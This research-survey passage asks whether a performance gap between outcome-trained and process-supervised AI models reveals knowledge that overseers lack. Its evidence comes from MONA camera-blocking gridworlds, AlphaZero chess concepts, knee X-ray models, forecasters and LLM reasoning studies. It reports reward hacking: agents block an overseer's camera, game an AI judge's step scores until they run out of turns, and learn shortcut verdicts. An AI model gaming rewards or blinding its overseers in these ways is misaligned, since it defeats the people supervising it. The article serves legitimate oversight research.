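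This is only partly true, because camera-blocking also contributes to the gap. An agent's approval might be so poor that it wanders for 50 moves, never scores and ends with −0.5 points. The gap between this agent and the camera-blocking one would be 1.84 − (−0.5) = 2.34 points, of which 1.44 come from learning to do the job properly and 0.9 from blocking the camera. An agent with an intermediate horizon can be used to measure the two parts separately if it does the job but doesn't learn to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues found that such a horizon existed even when the approval was very noisy.

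Where that safe range ends depends on the hack. In a modified grid with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the hack appeared. The researchers note that developers won't usually know how complicated a hack would have to be, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The task also provided clearer evidence about exploration. The researchers switched to a neural network trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and started it with a strategy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this strategy in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

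### What happens when the approval is itself learned

The approval in the basic gridworld experiment was better than any real overseer could provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when a program has to learn to give approval.

Heath began with the original comparison, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their neural-network runs. By the end of training, the ordinary RL agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained by MONA with ideal approval never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath reran the exact calculations for the small grid but took these percentages from the released data, so they confirm the original result without independently replicating it.

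In his new experiments, two simple statistical models replaced the ideal approval. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time.

On its own, the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole isn't going to manage the longer sequence of blocking a camera first. Heath makes this point himself. The best agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original runs, and he ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agents might have learned to do the job or to block the camera.

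The result is more useful for showing how much the gap depends on the process-trained agent. If a developer compared the same camera-blocking agent with each of the two MONA agents, the gap in reward would be much larger for the one with learned approval. The poor quality of the approval and the very short training might each explain some of the increase, but Heath's runs don't show how much each contributed.

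### How far the results carry

These experiments show that forbidden information and a faulty score can each produce a gap even when the overseers aren't missing any knowledge of the subject. They can't show how common either cause is, or that most gaps come from loopholes, because the researchers deliberately built a loophole into all three tasks. None of the tasks contained a clever, legitimate strategy that the overseers had overlooked, so the experiments couldn't test whether a gap can reveal one, as supporters hope.

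The tasks were also very simple. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task used a tiny grid. The overseers were fixed prompts and formulas rather than people, who might have become suspicious, looked more closely or changed their minds. Farquhar and colleagues call the tasks "model organisms", meaning cases simplified to make a problem easier to study, and they do not recommend training today's systems with MONA.

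Even a planted loophole doesn't always produce a gap. The researchers built another task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and earned the difference between their private limit and the price they paid. In every series, each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions, so the agents could have taken turns winning and paid almost nothing. The researchers expected agents trained with ordinary RL to learn this. Those agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards jumped when they did, but they never settled on one. By the end of training they had gone back to bidding up to their limits, just as the agents trained with MONA did. The researchers attributed this to problems with the training set-up, since the episodes were longer and two agents were learning at once.

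## Has such a gap ever turned out to be knowledge that experts lacked?

This has happened at least in board games. Programs that learned only from winning and losing have beaten programs that learned from experts' moves, and researchers have taught chess grandmasters some of what one of these programs discovered. In medicine, a neural network trained on patients' pain detected something in knee X-rays that radiologists' grades leave out, though nobody has established what it is. A forecasting tournament produced a similar gap between groups of people, for reasons that remain unclear. These comparisons are all less well matched than the MONA experiments, but nobody had planted the cause of the gap in advance, so researchers had to look for it.

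### Go: a program that never saw a human game

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On Move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players' usual principles allowed at that stage. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use the move as their main example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. Experts first took the move for a mistake, so they would probably have rejected it if they had been approving moves in advance.

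AlphaGo had studied human games before it improved by playing itself, so Move 37 doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. DeepMind made a closer comparison in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in expert human games. Uesato and colleagues would count this kind of imitation as process-based training. The human-trained network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

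The rules of Go determine who wins, so exploited scoring errors can't have caused the gap, but differences in the training set-up might have. AlphaGo Zero generated millions of games at its own level, while the other network had only recorded human games. Copying experts is also a weak form of process supervision, because they can approve better moves than they would have played. Training on their approval might have closed part of the gap, though probably not the part that came from moves like Move 37.

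### Chess: looking for the knowledge inside the program

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess in the same way and became far stronger than any person. Its strength does not prove that it has knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues point out that a program can be superhuman through computing power alone, through new ways of using existing knowledge, or through knowledge that people lack. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge.

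Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. To find something new, Schut and colleagues had to filter out what players already knew.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The network's activity at step *t* of a line is a long list of numbers, *z*ₜ. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, such that

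*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where + marks the preferred line and − a rejected one. Many lists can satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which strips out irrelevant detail. The result is a candidate concept, meaning something more strongly present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than in the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

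Most candidates were useless or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

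The researchers then applied a second filter, for novelty, by checking whether they could reconstruct each concept more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The novelty filter is the weaker of the two, because a concept could pass if people rarely reach the positions that call for it, even if a strong player would understand it at once.

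### Four grandmasters take the test

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, without labels or explanations of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

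| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight after the lesson, the same on three and worse on two.

One of the concepts illustrates what experts could learn from AlphaZero. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, which players conventionally value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice works only because Black's pawn has advanced and left the king exposed, and White would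 be lost without that pawn move. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards. Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but using it to prepare a sacrifice this far ahead surprised one of the best players in the world.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and their results don't support a stronger claim. No grandmaster took the second test without the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although the researchers think players at this level do that anyway.

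Even a real difference in play doesn't always mean that humans lack knowledge, because a grandmaster may know AlphaZero's move and reasonably prefer another. According to the preprint, people who are ahead often simplify the position to win quickly and safely, and in drawn positions they may complicate matters in the hope of a mistake. AlphaZero's training encouraged neither habit, because it assumed a perfect opponent and did not reward faster wins.

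### What it means that a concept can be taught

Teaching grandmasters is good evidence because it rules out explanations that a high score leaves open, such as greater computing power. A grandmaster doesn't have AlphaZero's computing power, so whatever they gain from a few examples has to be something a person can hold in mind and apply elsewhere. Testing them on new positions also rules out memorization.

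A rule can be easy to teach and still be bad. In the loan experiment, a clerk could have learned from a handful of cases to accept every Welsh applicant, and would then have matched the recorded answers on new applications, even though the rule is discriminatory. The chess concepts are more trustworthy because AlphaZero's moves win games under rules that nobody disputes. The grandmasters' test measured only how often they agreed with AlphaZero, so the conclusion that they had improved depends on AlphaZero being right.

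A failed lesson is weaker evidence than a successful one. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, giving up material for space. Schut and colleagues suggest that players may need more examples to learn this concept. They also noticed that players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. A developer trying to teach overseers what an outcome-trained model had learned, perhaps so that they could help retrain a process-supervised model, could easily give up too soon.

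### Knee X-rays: pain against radiologists' grades

Medicine has no outcome as clear as checkmate. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or the grades miss damage inside it.

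In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities tested the second possibility. They trained a neural network on 25,049 observations, each pairing an X-ray with the patient's own pain score for one knee. They tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. The radiologists' grades explained 10% of the variation in pain, and the network's predictions explained 16%.

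The difference was much larger for the team's main question, the racial disparity in pain. Black patients' pain was worse than other patients' by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and comparing patients with the same network prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the disparity and the network for 43%.

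This resembles the gap between outcome and process supervision, with patients' pain as the outcome and the radiologists' grades as the expert judgment. The match is loose because the network learned from experts as well as from outcomes. The team also trained it to predict the grades and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. They trained another network of the same design to predict the grades alone, but used it to check their image processing rather than as a competing predictor of pain.

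They put more work into ruling out dull explanations than most developers would:

- The network's scores are finer than a five-level grade, which might have given it an advantage. Sorting its predictions into five levels reduced the variation it explained only slightly, from 16% to 15%.
- It might have been giving new weights to features radiologists already record. Those features explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, but its power to predict pain was almost unchanged after the team accounted for them.
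- It might have been recognizing patients' race or income from the image and guessing their pain from that. Its predictions remained informative among patients of the same race, income and education.
- It might have learned the peculiarities of particular clinics. The team retrained it on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. It explained 13% of the variation on average, still more than the grades did.

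The diversity of the training data also mattered. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial disparity as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets. One would expect this difference if the networks were learning signs of pain that a scale based on white patients had left out.

The team could not determine which features of the knee the network was using, so nobody could teach them to radiologists and see whether the radiologists' predictions improved. In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used deep learning on ordinary X-rays to infer cartilage and meniscus damage that doctors normally identify with MRI. The pain network may have been detecting some of that damage, but this can't be the whole explanation. For the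 patients who had also had MRI scans, the 2021 team checked radiologists' MRI scores, which cover cartilage and the meniscus. Those scores accounted for only 2% of the racial disparity, against 52% for the network.

Other researchers have continued to predict pain from knee X-rays, but they have not settled whether models detect something radiologists miss. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks on more than 50,000 images, but took them from the same long-running study of arthritis patients, so they did not test a new population. Chavoshi (2025) used a different population, with 33,138 images from 17,157 patients, but the hypothesis was that general-purpose medical image models could capture signs of pain as well as specialized networks, which is a different question.

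### Knee X-rays again: predicting who drinks beer

Some of the same researchers later showed that an accurate prediction can mean little. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. The networks were surprisingly accurate, even though a knee contains no such information. Dartmouth Health, the hospital system that led the study, attributes the result to shortcuts such as differences between X-ray machines and clinical sites. Removing these cues barely helped, because the networks used others.

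A radiologist looking at the same images would presumably have to guess, and a network trained on radiologists' judgments would do no better. The outcome-trained network would therefore outperform it on held-out images from the same clinics, but the gap would reflect no medical knowledge. The researchers could be sure of this only because the prediction was absurd. A knee X-ray might plausibly show pain, so if a network predicted pain through a shortcut, the result would look like a discovery.

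For the pain network, testing on an unseen clinic is the best defence against this, because a cue that identifies one clinic is useless at another. This test would not catch a cue that all five clinics shared, so the team also checked factors such as body weight. Together, the checks make a physical sign of pain the most likely explanation. The evidence is still weaker than in chess, where the score is beyond dispute and experts could learn some of the ideas.

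### Forecasters judged on accuracy or on method

The forecasting tournament is closer to the original comparison in one respect, because the organizers randomly assigned people to be judged by process or by outcome. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, report on 1,850 volunteers who could answer up to 137 questions about world events over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All received the same 90-minute training in good forecasting practice.

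The organizers told one group that they would be judged only on accuracy, a second that they would be judged only on the quality of their forecasting process, and a third that both would count equally. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful people's written reasoning was. The other half measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often, so the process score did not depend only on the raters' approval.

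Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a forecaster gives. Someone who says an event is 75% likely, and sees it happen, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330.

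Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. A fixed advantage at the start can't explain this widening gap. Chang and colleagues think people judged on results were freer to experiment and so learned lessons that weren't in the guidelines.

This may be right, but nobody identified the lessons. Forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in every group, so the guidelines were not the problem. The process group may simply have spent its effort on writing good justifications. It also received scores once a month, while the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group also lost more of its members. Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

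There was also a rough test of whether the participants' knowledge could be taught, because other forecasters read their reasoning and could revise their own predictions. Readers revised 10.6% of the time after reading a comment from the process group and 8.2% of the time after reading one from the outcome group. Their accuracy improved by about the same amount per revision with either group's comments. If the outcome group had learned something valuable, readers did not pick it up from its comments. This is weak evidence against hidden lessons, since nobody had rewarded this group for explaining its reasoning. It does show that people judged on process became better at persuading readers to revise, without making each revision more helpful.

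Reward hacking is an unlikely cause of the gap because the tournament's score was hard to cheat. No volunteer could influence whether North Korea tested a missile, and forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they really believe.

Even so, accountability in people is only an analogy for training a model. The organizers changed what participants expected to be judged on, and participants then decided how hard to work and what to attempt. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whether or not the model has any view about being judged. The forecasters also arrived with a lifetime of knowledge, and everyone in the process group learned how the questions had turned out, so they could learn from results that did not count towards their scores. A model trained purely on approval gets no training signal from results.

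## How large is the gap in language models, and which way does it run?

Direct comparisons of language models mostly find a gap close to zero, or one that favours process training. In the clearest exceptions, either a model learned to exploit a process reward or training required solutions to be easy to check. Few of these experiments compare closely matched models, and the mathematics experiments use problems where overseers already understand every useful step. They are better evidence about how different kinds of feedback affect learning than about what overseers don't know.

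### Grade-school mathematics in 2022

Uesato and colleagues began with a 70-billion-parameter language model and the GSM8K word problems, using 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. For outcome training, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained it on the solutions that reached the right final answer, then repeated the cycle. The process-trained model, the one from the tutoring example, had learned to imitate solutions written by people. When tested, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer.

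The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the process-trained model got 22.3% wrong. The gap was −1.2 points, or about 16 problems. Outcome training nearly matched process training with far less human input, since it needed only the final number for each problem, not a full written solution.

The sign of the gap depended on the test procedure. The table below gives the gap in final-answer accuracy for the models just described and for a better-matched pair. Both models in the better-matched pair first imitated human solutions, then trained on output selected by a reward model. One reward model had learned from final answers and the other from human labels on individual steps.

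| Models compared | One solution per problem | Most common of 96 answers | Vote weighted by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer training and imitation | +4.7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Matched pair with different reward models | +3.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Developers would have seen a clear advantage for outcome training if they asked for one solution, but none if they took a vote over several. Outcome training probably makes a model give its most common answer more consistently, and voting gives any model the same benefit. The overseers knew the same things in every column, so their knowledge can't explain the change in sign.

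Another result helps explain why the matched pair performed so similarly. To train the outcome-based reward model, Uesato and colleagues labelled every step of a solution according to whether its final answer was right. If a solution went wrong at step four, they also labelled its three good steps "incorrect". Yet the trained reward model had largely learned to check steps, agreeing with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome-based labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the whole answer internally, but they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

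The two reward models also shared much of their training. Because the researchers had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions, they built the process-based reward model by starting from the outcome-based one. The 0.2-point gap between the models trained with these reward models is therefore weak evidence that the source of the labels makes no difference.

### Trace error as a second signal

The first two models had almost the same final-answer accuracy, but the outcome-trained model more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Among correctly answered problems, 19.8% of its solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the process-trained model. Raters again disagreed widely. The outcome-trained model's figure is 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough.

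Uesato and colleagues let models skip the 30% of problems where a reward model was least confident. This cut the error rate about fivefold for a model trained by imitation, but only threefold for one trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps it evaluates are reliable.

Developers can measure trace error alongside the gap, but they can't reliably tell from it which kind of training a model received. Training the outcome-based model on solutions chosen by the outcome-based reward model cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels.

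A high trace error is also ambiguous on harder tasks. If a rater marks down a step in an unfamiliar chip layout, the step may be wrong, or the rater may have failed to understand a good idea. There is no such doubt when a step implies that a day contains two days, because any adult can see the mistake.

### Choosing between solutions in 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* found a much larger advantage for process supervision, but it compared reward models, not the models that write solutions. Lightman and colleagues kept one solution-writing model fixed and trained reward models to choose among its attempts. Neither kind of supervision could teach that model new methods, so the experiment could not show whether outcome training leads a model to find useful steps that overseers would reject.

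On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process-trained reward model led to the right answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained one 63.8%, a gap of −9.1 points (outcome minus process). Taking the writer's most common answer scored 61.3%, so the outcome-trained reward model added only 2.5 points.

These two reward models were trained on very different data. The outcome-trained one used about ten times as many solutions, while the process-trained one used mainly wrong solutions that looked convincing. *Let's Verify Step by Step* therefore includes a smaller, better-controlled test, in which the best process-trained reward model supervised small reward models built with about 200 times less computing power. The small models all trained on identical solutions, and process supervision still performed better.

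The likely reason is that step labels also show where the first mistake is. This helps only if the overseer can find the mistake, and here the overseer was a much stronger model than the models it trained. One would expect a negative gap when the overseer is more capable than the model it trains.

### The cost of checkable solutions in 2024

The legibility tax, the accuracy that developers give up for checkable solutions, runs in the opposite direction. Kim and Lee report that it was about 20 points in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. That experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, and most of the verifiers were trained with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the solver.

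The more accurate model began solving each problem in several ways, and later its writing became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably.

The model had become worse at presenting its work. Despite the 20-point gap and the pages of unreadable reasoning, nothing in the results suggests that it knew any mathematics the contractors didn't. These were grade-school problems, and the contractors had been able to judge the model's solutions reliably before this training.

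The outcome also depended on the verifier's size. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak solvers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the solver, the solver performed well but its solutions were still hard to read. The researchers could not rule out bad tuning as the cause of either result. They also used a single model for the helpful and "sneaky" roles, and suggest that this may be why its accuracy as a helper fell towards the end of each training round.

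Kim and Lee removed almost all of the tax with a separate translator, which kept the original solver's answer 99.8% of the time. They rewarded the translator for persuading the verifier only when that answer was correct, so making the solver's mistakes convincing earned no reward. The translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step-level rewards

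*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists step-level reward models among the developers' unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and even harder to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling was too slow to scale. They also concluded that a learned reward model would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that retraining it would use more computing power and complicate the process.

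DeepSeek's developers did find process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which fits the 2023 result. They also cautioned that their failure did not prove the method couldn't work. The report gives no score for a process-trained version, so we can't infer the size of the gap from DeepSeek's decision. The developers dropped process rewards because of cost and label quality, and both reasons could hold even if outcome training had taught the model nothing that people don't already know.

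DeepSeek hoped that outcome training would help its model find better ways to reason. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked solutions, because human examples might have limited this search. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard set of competition mathematics rose from about 55% to 90%. There is no process-trained counterpart for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from methods that overseers would have failed to approve.

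The report also measures a small loss in performance from making the reasoning more readable. During outcome training, the models tended to mix languages in their reasoning. When the developers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for sticking to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding became slightly worse.

### Agents that search, analyse data and edit video

More recent comparisons cover AI agents as well as mathematics, but they often define "process training" differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes in its survey that developers often combine step rewards with outcome rewards. A model trained on both still gets credit for any step that works, whether or not an overseer understands it. Whether it outperforms a model trained only on outcomes probably depends on whether the step rewards helped or hindered its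 learning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, studied agents that search for documents before answering a question. They report that their process-trained agent, which used about 5,000 training questions, had better average results across five sets of questions than an outcome-trained agent that used 90,000. They scored each step by how well several continuations turned out, as with the automatic step labels described earlier, but also lowered the score for longer routes. If each step multiplies the score by 0.9, a perfect answer is worth 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five.

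The scores came from final answers, so the result doesn't measure what overseers understand. The training algorithm also differed, and the process-trained agent learned from examples generated by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues show that their method as a whole needs less data, but they can't attribute the difference to step rewards alone.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, ahead of an agent trained only on outcomes. The gap was negative because the outcome-trained agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when it had largely stopped trying different approaches. The process-trained agent kept exploring, and its reward kept rising.

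The most informative agent experiment involves video editing. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares an agent trained on outcomes alone with agents trained by the same algorithm on outcomes plus an AI judge's score for each turn. The agent trained with a fixed weight on the judge's score did worse than the outcome-trained agent on all but one type of task. After the thirtieth update, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It reached the length limit before finishing 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-trained agent. It had apparently learned to keep taking actions that the judge scored highly until it had no turns left to deliver the video.

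The researchers then gradually reduced the weight of the judge's score during training. On three types of task, the agent now averaged 0.568, against 0.559 for outcome training alone. On the fourth, precise cutting, it scored 0.141 above the untrained model, against 0.050 for outcome training. The change in training schedule turned the gap from positive to slightly negative, with the same task and the same kind of judge.

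A positive gap can therefore come from reward hacking by the process-trained model. The survey describes a common form, in which models add many correct but irrelevant reasoning steps. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that a system of cooperating models collapsed after only 30 training steps when a process reward model scored each turn, and attributes the collapse to reward hacking. Any working outcome-trained system would have easily beaten it, and developers who took that gap as a sign of hidden knowledge would have investigated the outcome-trained system when the fault was in the process-trained one.

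### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

AI judges are models that compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers use them to evaluate other models and to provide rewards, so a judge can act as an overseer. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (ACL 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reach the same verdicts as people do so for the same reasons.

They took comparisons that experts had already explained and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Each AI judge then listed its most important reasons. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also found, so a judge that finds three out of four scores 75% on that case. Each reason can match only one expert point, which stops a judge from scoring well with one vague remark.

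In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Experts preferred the second of two sets, partly because the first left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 found three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second set, but it found none of those points and praised the emojis and labels instead. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

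Training on verdicts alone made this problem worse. The researchers trained one set of judges to match only the experts' verdicts and another to match both verdicts and reasons. The results below show combined accuracy on two benchmarks and rationale consistency on the experts' explanations.

| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 14-billion-parameter judge | – | 76.8% | 82.9% |
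| Accuracy, 30-billion-parameter judge | – | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

During training, both methods earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, but the judges' explanations differed. When judges were trained on verdicts alone, the share of their reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% to 62%. These judges had learned shortcuts for picking winners instead of checking the evidence. Training on reasons alone also failed, because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

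Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but AI safety researchers usually use that term for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. This experiment didn't test for such aims, and a judge that praises emojis may simply be inaccurate.

Rationale consistency has the same ambiguity as trace error. It measures agreement with human experts, so a judge would also score poorly if it had noticed something valid that they had missed. That is unlikely here, given the rise in one-sided praise. If the judge were more capable than the experts, a low score would be much harder to interpret.

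*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with other judges, and rewarding agreement with human critiques again improved accuracy. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an AI overseer, correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time on its own, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Much of the value of these process rewards evidently came from the human critiques used as a reference.

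### The results side by side

The table lists the main comparisons in roughly chronological order. A positive gap means the model trained only on outcomes, or only for correctness, scored higher.

| Source | Task | Compared with outcome training | Metric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school maths | Imitation of human solutions | Final answers, by vote | −1.2 points |
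| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school maths | Reward model trained on step labels | Final answers, by weighted vote | +0.2 points |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Science and maths exams | Reward model trained on step labels | Right answer chosen | −9.1 points |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Grade-school maths | Training for checkable solutions | Final answers | about +20 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering questions by searching | Step scores computed from answers | Match with known answers | Negative |
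| *Rewarding the Scientific Process* | Data analysis | Process rewards | Accuracy | Negative |
| *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* | Video editing | Outcomes plus fixed step rewards | Task score | Positive on most tasks |
| *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* | Video editing | Outcomes plus fading step rewards | Task score, three task types | −0.009 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Judging answers | Verdicts plus human reasons | Accuracy on two benchmarks | −4.3 and −6.1 points |

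None of the positive gaps has been shown to come from knowledge that overseers lacked. The negative gaps deserve some suspicion too, because several come from papers that propose a new process-based method and use outcome training as the baseline. Those researchers had more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. The comparisons also use small or older models, none close to the strongest systems available in late 2026.

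### What a zero or negative gap implies

A gap of zero doesn't show that overseers understand everything useful the model does. In the earlier example of two opening placements, the overseers underrated the better one by 18 points, but there was no gap because they still ranked it first. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves more generally that process rewards lead to the best possible outcome if every action with the highest total process reward, including the rewards that follow it, is also among the best for the final result.

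Ties can also cause trouble. If the process reward rates a good action and a bad one equally, a process-trained model may settle on either, so two runs with the same overseers could produce different gaps. The paper also warns about scores that depend only on the latest information. For example, an overseer who has forgotten an earlier warning that a data file was corrupted might approve an analysis of it because the latest chart looks fine.

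A negative gap has a more definite implication, which is that the two training runs differ in something besides what the overseers know, and the original argument no longer applies. If the outcome-trained model does worse on the training tasks, it has not found the best available strategy for the score it was optimizing, perhaps because it explored too little or had too few examples. If it does worse only on new tasks, it may have learned something that doesn't carry over to them.

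An outcome-trained model could have hidden knowledge even if the process-trained model scores higher. Suppose the outcome-trained model gains 6 points from steps its overseers don't understand, while the process-trained model gains 10 points from more detailed feedback. The gap (outcome minus process) is −4, so a developer who investigates only positive gaps won't look for the source of the 6 points.

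### Why mathematics is a poor place to look

A gap can reveal hidden knowledge only if some steps look bad to overseers but still improve the result. School mathematics has few such steps. A step that looks wrong to a competent reader usually is wrong and leads to a wrong answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore teaches a model much the same steps that an overseer would approve.

*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) argues that models learn to judge steps simply by being rewarded for solving mathematics problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tests a related idea in models trained as judges. The judge labels each step of a solution and decides whether the final answer is correct, but only its decision about the answer affects its reward. In mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter judge's score for locating errors rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On agent tasks,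 the average improvement was only 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model.

The paper explains the difference with a lower limit on how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ difficulty of the verdict − uncertainty from the judge's errors − uncertainty that remains when every step label is known

We can measure each term in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose a judge can't tell without reasoning whether a solution is right, so the first term is 1. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time after reasoning, the second term is 0.29. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is correct, so the last term is close to 0 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.71 bits about the steps. In an agent task, knowing every step label might still leave a 20% chance of failure. The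 last term is then 0.72 and the lower limit falls just below zero, so the judge could become very good at predicting success without learning which steps are correct.

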